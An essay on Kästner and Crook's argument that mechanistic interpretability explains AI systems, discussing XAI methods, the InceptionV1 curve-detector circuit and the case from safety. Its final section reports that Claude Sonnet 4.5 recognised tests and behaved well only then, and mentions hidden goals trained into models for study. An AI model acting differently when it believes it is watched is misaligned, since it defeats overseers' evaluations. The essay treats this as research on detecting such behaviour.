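# Kästner and Crook's case that mechanistic interpretability explains AI systems

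## Opacity, explanation and mechanism: what the paper starts from

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network by its internal parts and their interactions. A neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, and it learns from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, by Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), connects this research, much of it done in industry, with the philosophy of biology. Both are philosophers at the University of Bayreuth. They posted a preprint in November 2023, and the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* published the final version in October 2024.

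Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms, by finding the working parts and establishing how these produce the behaviour of the whole. They also argue that theorists of explainable AI (XAI), the wider field that tries to make opaque AI systems understandable, should count this as a distinct strategy with its own benefits and drawbacks. A reader could accept the second claim and still doubt the first, since a strategy can be distinct even if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

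### What the builders of a network do not know

Before training starts, programmers choose a network's architecture: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the way the units connect, the formula by which a unit turns its inputs into an output, the measure of error and the learning algorithm. The algorithm then works through the training examples and adjusts the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another, to reduce the error. Kästner and Crook call the result of this process the learned structure, and this is what they want explained.

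Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers can usually print out every weight in a network. Yet developers are often the first to ask for further explanation. One reason is that the weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others. Another is that networks often learn to represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to single weights, so someone who reads the weights one at a time will miss these representations. Size adds to the difficulty. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

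An AI system can be opaque even when its numbers are accessible. Kästner and Crook take their notion of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations in science. He defines a system as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (EREs) at that time. Humphreys did not analyse the term "epistemically relevant element" further. Zednik reads an element as something like a step in the processing, which becomes epistemically relevant when a person can cite it to explain another step or the system's output. Kästner and Crook define an ERE as any robust pattern that underlies or maintains a system's behaviour and matters to what the person wants to find out.

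Opacity therefore depends on a person's interests as well as their knowledge. Zednik illustrates this with a program that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller needs to know what kind of entry goes into the income and date-of-birth fields and which output to pass on to the back office. An engineer who has to improve the program needs to know about the variables between input and output. The same program can therefore be clear to the teller and opaque to the engineer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports the view, citing Zednik, that there are several black box problems rather than one.

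Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases in which a person cannot come to know the relevant elements at all. Zednik notes that this limit is a practical one, which depends on time, money and computing power and can change with better methods. Kästner and Crook need the weaker notion, because their advice to researchers would be pointless if no one could come to know the structure that networks learn.

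Kästner and Crook define explanation broadly. They assume that any information which removes opacity by uncovering EREs can serve as an explanation, so a short list of influential words is an explanation for somebody who wanted to know which words were influential. Since existing XAI methods can explain in this sense, Kästner and Crook have to show that these methods miss some EREs and that some people need to know them.

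### Divide and conquer

Kästner and Crook describe contemporary XAI as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop a range of explanation methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. The strategy suits a field in which a loan applicant and a software engineer want different explanations, and Kästner and Crook discuss two of its successes.

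Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions of any classifier. Suppose a program has labelled an email as spam. LIME makes many copies of the email with words deleted at random, runs the program on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, in which each word has a weight for or against "spam". Copies that resemble the original have more influence on the fit. If f is the program, g the simple model, π(z) the closeness of a copy z to the original, and z′ the list of which words are present in z, LIME looks for the g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps the result short enough to read. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of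 deleting words.

A LIME explanation gives the user a few weighted words or image patches, which can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages from outside the newsgroups. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. Of 27 graduate students who looked at its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

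LIME's linear model holds near one input and may be badly wrong elsewhere. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to that input, there may be no faithful linear model. The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can show that the sepia tone is the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks. They also offer a procedure that selects a varied set of explained predictions to give an impression of the whole model, but these local explanations still don't describe the inside of the network. LIME can show that snow counted towards "wolf", but not how the network detects snow or what else it does with the units involved.

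Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by a decision. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program holds the network's weights fixed and searches for an input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). Here f is the network, x is the actual application, y′ is the desired result and d is a measure of distance. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance measure that favours changing only a few variables, because people can understand and act on a short list.

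Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand why a decision was made, give them grounds for contesting it, and let them know what they could change. They stress that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic, which they deliberately left out. They also warn that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not include a change of race, but this does not show that race played no part in the predictions for them.

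Kästner and Crook object that neither method reveals how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, and that neither lets anyone predict how the system will behave in new contexts. The first point is hardly in dispute, since both methods treat the model as a black box by design. The second is too strong as stated. People who had seen LIME's explanations were good at picking out which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better on unfamiliar web pages, and a student who has noticed that an image classifier relies on snow can guess how it will label a husky photographed in winter. But these methods give no assurance about inputs unlike those someone thought to examine, and this weaker claim is enough for the argument. Kästner and Crook add that running several such methods independently and pooling the results would not reveal the network's overall organisation either. This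 much bolder claim rests on their view of what coordinated research can do that separate methods cannot.

### Explanation by mechanism

For their alternative, Kästner and Crook turn to the new mechanism, a movement in the philosophy of science that took shape in the 1990s. It opposed the covering-law model, on which scientists explain a phenomenon by deriving it from a law of nature and the particular circumstances. That model never fitted biology well. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, give an example from the way cells harvest energy from food and store it in ATP. One might state as a law that, in the last phase of the process, a cell makes at most three ATP molecules for each oxygen molecule it consumes. A biologist would not accept this as an explanation and would want to know why the pattern holds. It holds because the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the chain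 of reactions that ends in water.

That answer describes a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from some set-up to some end state. On their view, to describe the mechanism for a phenomenon is to explain the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. They avoid referring to a start and a finish because that suggests a production line, whereas biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger systems around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" definition that many philosophers have since adopted. It requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible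 for the phenomenon, and drops the requirements of regularity and function.

Mechanisms also contain mechanisms. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use the eye as an example. The eye turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve because a lens focuses the light on the retina and the retina converts it into nerve signals. The retina can do this because it contains rods and cones, cells whose electrical state changes with the light that reaches them. A rod responds to light because a molecule called rhodopsin absorbs it and sets off reactions that close channels in the cell's membrane.

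Each step down in this example leads to a lower level in Craver's sense, in which one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. These levels are local. Rhodopsin is a level below the rod because of its role in the rod, but there is no answer to whether it is above or below some molecule in the liver. These levels also differ from the layers of a neural network, which are successive stages of processing, whereas an item at a lower level is a working part of the item above it.

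Mechanists call a model "phenomenal" if it describes what goes into a mechanism, what comes out and what modulates it, but not the relevant causal structure inside, according to a definition cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. LIME's linear model is phenomenal in this sense, for a small region of a network's behaviour. Mechanists still see some value in such knowledge. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if nobody mentions what smoke does to cells, and low income can explain a refused loan in the same way. But neither explanation helps us understand how the underlying mechanism works. Kästner and Crook's complaint about XAI resembles Bechtel and Abrahamsen's about the ATP ratio.

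### What the paper borrows

Kästner and Crook mainly borrow the idea of functional organisation, which they define as the organised activities of a system's functionally relevant components. They also borrow the idea of nested levels, so that a network's behaviour is produced by components that are themselves made up of smaller components. From the life sciences they also adopt strategies of discovery, such as splitting a capacity into sub-functions and looking for the parts that carry these out. Their premise is that, beyond a certain complexity, researchers do better to study AI systems as they would organisms than to treat them merely as technical artefacts. This is reasonable, because no designer gave the parts of a trained network their functions, so researchers can't ask a designer what a part is for, as they could with an ordinary machine.

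Kästner and Crook count any structure that serves a specific function as a component, even one spread over many neurons, the single units of the network. This agrees with the mechanists, who do not require the parts of a mechanism to sit in one place. Kästner and Crook can also stay out of the disputes over definitions, because their argument works equally well whether a definition refers to activities or operations, and whether or not it requires regularity. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the new mechanism complain that the notion has become so broad as to be trivial. If almost any organised system qualifies, calling a trained network a mechanism does little by itself to support their case, and much depends on whether researchers can find the network's components and show what they do.

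Kästner and Crook see mechanistic interpretability as complementary to existing XAI methods such as LIME and counterfactual explanations. They acknowledge that their approach is the more demanding one. It requires technical knowledge, scientific skill, money and time, and an account of a single phenomenon may need several rounds of revision. They accept that this effort and money might be justified only where the stakes are high, and that a system's overall organisation is sometimes irrelevant to what people need to know. They also expect the two approaches to help each other. Researchers can use existing XAI methods in a mechanistic investigation, and an investigation that finds new EREs can help others refine those methods or choose better between them.

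## Coordinated discovery and the curve detector example

Kästner and Crook recommend what they call a pattern recognition practice instead of separate XAI methods. The idea comes from *Discovering Patterns* (2019), in which Kästner and the philosopher Philipp Haueis asked what norms guide scientists as they look for mechanisms. Kästner and Haueis wanted an account that fits what scientists do and states the general principles behind it.

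A pattern, in this sense, is any non-random arrangement within a system. The smallest steps in finding one are epistemic operations, concrete actions such as measuring a unit's output, changing a weight or plotting data. Researchers combine these operations into epistemic activities, and Kästner and Crook discuss three. Decomposition means splitting a capacity into sub-functions, so that recognising a dog might become detecting fur, eyes and a snout. Localisation means assigning a sub-function to a part of the system. Recomposition means rebuilding all or part of the system from what researchers have learned about its parts.

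This work becomes a practice when a research community shares tools, concepts and standards of evidence. For Kästner and Crook, the two most important standards are that a hypothesis has support from several kinds of evidence and that researchers rule out rival explanations. Researchers start with a guess about the parts, use it to decide what to measure, and revise it as the results come in. The community refines its standards along the way.

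### The study of InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook's one detailed example is a study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. They studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that learned to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. A neuron in this network receives inputs from a small patch of the previous layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect a shape anywhere in the image.

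In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed investigating such a network empirically, much as a biologist investigates an organism. They defined a "feature" as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is often a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

The team started with feature visualisation. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly, and the finished image suggests what the neuron responds to. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that for ten neurons in a layer called 3b, the result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the program for producing varied images. The team used these pictures as labels and sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families such as Gabor filters (which respond to edges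 at a particular angle), colour contrasts, lines and curves. Each member of the curve family responds most strongly to a different orientation. Layer 3b is the last of these five layers, though Kästner and Crook call it the third. It is third only among the four successive layers that contain curve neurons.

A neuron might behave differently on ordinary photographs, so the team examined one of the ten, 3b:379, in detail. It fired in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into those showing a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing orientation or no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The images that produced the strongest responses consistently showed curves. Weak responses were far more common and harder to interpret. When the team weighted each level of response by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves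 accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and found faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had labelled as having none.

Many of the images that most excited 3b:379 were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this, the team worked out which neurons in the previous layer had caused the response. Before the cut-off at zero, a neuron's total is a sum of terms w·a, where a is the output of an earlier neuron and w is the weight on it, so each term gives one earlier neuron's contribution. These contributions came from the curves in the pictures. The team also drew artificial curves, which excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour made little difference, and neither did filling in the shape. Sharp angles excited the neurons less, but the response grew as the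 team rounded the corner. But the detectors were fragile, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

These experiments show what the neurons detect, and the team followed the connections back to the input to find out how they detect it. An early curve detector in layer 3a connects to a detector in 3b with the same orientation through a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along the larger one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Each member of the family has the same layout, rotated, so there is much less to understand. Further back, Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed the line and early curve detectors that the network combines into its curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000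 parameters, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Finally, the team built a curve-detecting network by hand. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares this network with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. However, the hand-built detectors did not cope with changes of colour and texture as well as the originals do.

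### How severe the test was

Kästner and Crook consider this recomposition a severe enough test to justify confidence in the team's account of how the circuit is organised. They take the idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and very probably would not have agreed so well if it had been false. Whether the recomposition meets this standard depends on how likely the two networks were to respond alike if the team was wrong about how InceptionV1 detects curves.

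If the team had overlooked something essential, such as a kind of neuron the network needs to tell a curve from a straight line, the hand-built network would very probably have failed. The match is therefore good evidence against an omission of this kind, at least for plain drawn curves.

The hand-built network's match with InceptionV1 shows that the proposed mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. Different networks can compute the same function, so the two could have matched even if InceptionV1 detects curves with a different arrangement of parts. The builders also knew what response they were aiming for. Any well-designed neuron that fires for curves at one orientation, and less as the curve turns away, will have much the same profile as the originals. "Approximate" also leaves it unclear how large a difference would have counted as a failure. Nothing here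 makes a good match improbable if the account of the organisation is false, so by Mayo's definition the test was not severe for the claim that Kästner and Crook rest on it.

The weights of InceptionV1 itself are better evidence for the organisation. Biologists often have to infer which cells are connected, but here the connections are known exactly, and it would be a strange coincidence if positive weights formed a curve in a neuron that did something other than detect curves. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) discusses the same study and, like Kästner and Crook, takes the match as evidence that the team had found the circuit's real organisation. But Rabiza also describes recomposition as an optional stage of discovery, which seems closer to its role here.

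The drawn curves were a more severe test, though of a different hypothesis. Kästner and Crook point out that the neurons might have specialised in a limited set of curved objects. A detector for clocks and wheels would be unlikely to respond so strongly to a bare arc, whatever its colour. The result shows what the neurons detect, but not how they detect it.

Later work found parts that the team had missed. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched the same layer with sparse autoencoders, which describe its activity in terms of directions instead of single neurons. Some of these directions responded to curves at the missing orientations. One double curve neuron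 split mainly into two directions for single curves and one for double curves, and the double curve direction shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder toward sparser descriptions. Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. The results do not refute the account of the original ten neurons, but a hand-built copy of those ten could not have revealed that others had been missed.

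A harder test would involve changing InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues say that people who understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In Olah's example from another part of the network, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. For curves, researchers could delete the small weights they don't understand, or replace the natural circuit with the hand-built one, and measure the effect on later layers.

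It would also help to quantify how much of the original behaviour a simplified circuit preserves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises the questions of what justifies the choice of connections in the Distill team's diagram of a car detector, and how much of the neuron's original response survives. Its method finds circuits automatically by removing connections, and measures how well the response is preserved as fewer remain.

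### From a local finding to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed standard than Mayo's. It compares interpretability research with the history of neuroscience and proposes five principles for getting from an observation inside a network to a claim about its mechanism. It presents these as questions to revisit, not as a checklist every study must complete.

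One principle is to distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. An experimenter can show that behaviour depends on a part by damaging it, and still not know what the part does. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The immediate effect came from disrupting circuits further on, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly make up for the removal of earlier ones. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the operation they think a part performs and to work out what should change, and what should not, if they are right.

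The curve study did well at identifying roles, because the team read from the weights what the early curve detectors contribute to the later ones. It is weaker on intervention. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and none involves removing or altering a part of InceptionV1.

Another principle distinguishes what the parts do from how they are organised. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Neurons in both halves of this area are active before the animal moves. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Evidently, each half can sustain the preparation and restore the other. Experimenters could not have learned this by recording the neurons in only one half.

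The Distill team described the organisation of the curve circuit in detail, and by rebuilding it they showed that parts arranged in this way can detect curves. But rebuilding the circuit cannot show the kind of dependence that the mouse experiment uncovered. Finding out whether the line detectors would be enough to keep the later curve detectors working if the early ones failed requires an experiment on the trained network.

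The study's record on the other three principles is mixed:

- Researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. Olah and colleagues allowed for features made up of several neurons, but in the curve study they worked mainly with single neurons. Gorton's findings suggest that this was the wrong unit for part of the family.
- Researchers should check that the network uses the information it represents. The team traced connections forward and found that detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature draw on the curve neurons as expected. This is good evidence of use, but not of how much the final classification depends on it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.
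- Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers, but they call this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns the detectors more than the wiring behind them.

Hu and colleagues add that every such inference depends on how researchers measure. They warn that feature visualisation can produce striking pictures with little connection to the network's computation. The Distill team guarded against this by checking its visualisations against photographs and drawn shapes, the kind of coordination Kästner and Crook admire.

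### Coordination as a definition

Kästner and Crook also define mechanistic interpretability by coordination. They say it differs from traditional XAI in how researchers apply their methods, not in which methods they use. They therefore count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers use it to try to locate high-level concepts and processes in a trained model. Its inventors had presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which they understood more narrowly as decomposing networks into circuits.

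Other researchers define mechanistic interpretability differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish two technical senses of the term. In the narrow sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that connect a network's input to its output through its internal representations. In the broad sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic. They also find two cultural senses, in which the term covers either the work of a particular community or the whole field of interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification.

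Kästner and Crook's definition differs from both the broad and the narrow technical definitions. A single look inside a model satisfies the broad definition but not theirs, which requires a coordinated programme. The narrow definition requires causal methods, whereas theirs requires systematic inquiry by any method. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The curve study would not meet it, because its account stops at layer 3b, long before the network's final classification.

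This breadth makes part of the contrast with other XAI true by definition. If researchers used existing XAI methods to search systematically for a network's functional organisation, Kästner and Crook would call the result mechanistic interpretability. Even if that search succeeded, it would not count against their claim that separate methods cannot reveal this organisation. The breadth also makes it hard to say where coordination begins. Kästner and Crook cite later researchers' use of circuits as a sign that the field is cumulative, but developers of LIME-style methods also build on one another's tools.

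One claim in their argument does not depend on the definition. LIME and counterfactual explanations use only a model's inputs and outputs, and two networks with different internal organisation can produce the same output for every input. Combining such methods therefore could not tell the two networks apart. But this is an argument for looking inside the network, which researchers can also do with a single method.

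The case for coordination has to rest on what several internal methods achieve together, and the Distill study gives it mixed support. Kästner and Crook say that only a pattern recognition practice could have made the curve circuit accessible. *Curve Detectors* reports that the team expected to spend a week on this family of neurons and spent months, but understood the basics at first glance. The team regards feature visualisation and a set of example images, taken together, as strong evidence of what a neuron does. They needed the longer investigation mainly to rule out rival explanations and to work out how the neurons were connected.

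## Holistic explanation and the argument from safety

Kästner and Crook think society needs to know how AI systems work as a whole. They define a holistic explanation as one that captures the entire functional structure of a trained model, usually in diagrams with accompanying text. The account of the curve circuit would be a small part of a holistic explanation of InceptionV1.

XAI researchers already distinguish local from global methods. A local method, such as LIME, explains one output of a model. A global method describes the whole model, but not necessarily its parts. One example is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for a program that scores loan applications, a researcher sets every applicant's income to £20,000, averages the scores, and repeats this for other incomes. The curve shows how the average score depends on income, but not how the program computes each score. Kästner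 and Crook accept that an ideal global method could yield a holistic explanation, but they say that no existing method comes close.

Kästner and Crook also use "holistic" more loosely, explaining in a footnote that it signals a focus on how a system's functional organisation implements its behaviour. A good account of one part of a network could have that focus without capturing the network's entire structure. The argument from safety is much stronger if it does not require a complete explanation.

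### The argument

Kästner and Crook do not number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. To use an AI system safely where the stakes are high, people must be able to anticipate its behaviour in situations that testing has not covered.
2. This requires generalisable knowledge of the system's functional organisation.
3. Single explanation methods, applied context by context, do not supply this knowledge.
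4. Coordinated mechanistic inquiry can supply it.

The claim about testing is hard to deny. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, and there are vastly more possible colour photographs. Testers can only try a sample of inputs, and the system may later receive others that are nothing like them. Kästner and Crook still want rigorous testing, but they regard mechanistic work as a necessary complement.

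The claim that safety requires mechanistic explanation may be too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and trials can show that a drug is safe enough without revealing its mechanism. But trials work because future patients resemble the ones tested. A neural network may receive inputs unlike its test set, some from people trying to make it fail, so there is more reason to study a network's mechanism than there was to study aspirin's.

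Kästner and Crook compare single XAI methods to EEG, which records electrical potentials in the brain but cannot reveal its structure. Each XAI method likewise picks up one kind of information, and the results of several methods often remain unconnected. This applies even to methods for inspecting the inside of a network. They cite a 2024 paper by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who examined feature visualisation and another such method and concluded that neither is enough to establish what a part of a network does.

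### What CLIP and the AI Act support

Kästner and Crook's main example of an unforeseen failure is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that written labels could cause it to misclassify objects. For example, CLIP could classify an apple with a label reading "phone" as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one would have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. A method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered to the classification, but not why.

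Goh and colleagues also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can see how the written name of a thing might affect CLIP's output as much as the thing itself, and can predict that other labels will work too. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

This is good evidence that mechanistic knowledge is useful, but the knowledge was partial. A finding about one kind of neuron was enough to explain the failure, even though Goh and colleagues had no account of CLIP's entire functional structure. An imaginative tester might also have found the failure without examining the model's internals, since CLIP learned from internet images, many of which contain writing. The finding about the neurons gives a reason to expect the same failure with many other labels and objects.

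Kästner and Crook also appeal to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and be able to intervene. Kästner and Crook argue that all this depends crucially on a detailed understanding of the system's overall functional organisation. The wording seems to require less. An overseer can know that a scanner misreads labelled objects without knowing which neurons are responsible, and can intervene by switching the scanner off. Discovering the limitation in the first place may take mechanistic work, but the developer would normally do that.

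Later in the paper, Kästner and Crook cite the Act in support of a more modest standard. They say researchers need not explain a model "all the way down" to its parameters, and that relatively abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough. They offer no general criterion for how much detail is enough, because people want mechanistic knowledge for very different purposes.

An abstract account of an entire network could still be holistic, just as a map that shows only a country's motorways still covers the whole country. The CLIP finding is more like a street plan of one town, which is detailed but partial.

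Completeness matters most to someone who wants to rule failures out, since a finding about one group of neurons cannot show that the rest of the network is harmless. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, Nanda describes an older hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer a model and could then be sure it contained no deception. This is the best reason to want a holistic explanation in the strict sense, but it sets a very high standard, because any part that researchers leave unexplained could contain the deception.

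### Whether large models are too complex

Kästner and Crook first consider the objection that large models are hopelessly complex. They agree that nobody could inspect the parameters of a model like GPT-3 one by one. But researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur within a network, as the curve detector does at different orientations. Kästner and Crook also expect researchers to automate some of the work.

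Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the objection more forcefully. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that a few components would lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the mechanistic approach reductionist and recommend starting from higher-level properties. They favour representation engineering, which they report researchers have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

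The charge of reductionism does not fit Kästner and Crook well, because their notion of a component is broad. A biologist can describe the mechanism of circulation in terms of the heart and blood vessels without starting from molecules. Kästner and Crook also count representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, as mechanistic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but an explanation must be short enough for people to understand. They argue that compressing the model into such a short explanation loses the edge cases, unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise there. The argument from safety is about unusual situations, so a holistic explanation that omits them will not do what Kästner and Crook want it to do.

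The example of CLIP suggests a partial answer. A labeled apple is an edge case for anyone testing an image classifier, but a short account of CLIP's neurons explains why CLIP misclassifies it, because the failure follows from how the model generally works. Other failures may depend on thousands of small quirks, which no short account will capture. Even in the curve circuit, the Distill team left many of the smaller weights unexplained. It is unclear how many dangerous failures are like CLIP's.

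Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's track record, and describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent". Some of their evidence is irrelevant, such as a 2020 paper which found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. Saliency maps are not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense. Their stronger example is from DeepMind, where researchers reported in 2023 that they had spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but the explanation was evidently incomplete, because these components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

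More recent work is much more hopeful. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returned to InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

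Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A holistic explanation also has to cover how the neurons work together, not only what each one responds to. But if his figures are right, a model's size is less of an obstacle than Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose.

### Prediction and control

Another objection is that mechanistic interpretability will not predict how AI systems behave in social contexts, which is what matters once people are using them. Kästner and Crook concede that it cannot precisely predict all the effects of using a model in a particular setting. They reply that knowledge of a system's organisation generalises better to new settings than the results of single XAI methods do, and that the ability to intervene on a trained model may help people control it after its release.

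Later work has supported the reply about control, though that work involves little explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, roughly meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. It found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

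Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. The difference between the two recordings is called a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activity during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent great effort, did no better than the steering vector. So people can control a model to some extent without a holistic explanation, and even without much coordinated inquiry. But the researchers had to work with the model's internals because behavioural tests had stopped working.

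Interpreting the result takes more understanding than producing it. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is verifying that the behaviour came from awareness of the test and not from side effects of the intervention. To do so, researchers need to rule out rival explanations, as Kästner and Crook recommend.

The DeepMind team changed its aim for several reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave an error in their description of a network, and that error shows no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. And models now carry out long tasks with many steps and outside tools, so there is far more to explain. These are reasons to doubt that anyone will soon have a complete explanation of a large model. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several, and do not say that it is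 useless or should stop. They want researchers to judge it by what it helps people do.

For this purpose they use proxy tasks, problems on today's models that stand in for those they expect later. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Nanda and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can help with this, though results were disappointing when the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Such a task tests whether understanding is useful, which is mostly assumed in the argument from safety.

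A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. If the commenter is right, a lack of early benefits is weak evidence about the eventual value of a complete explanation. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on such an explanation to keep present systems safe.

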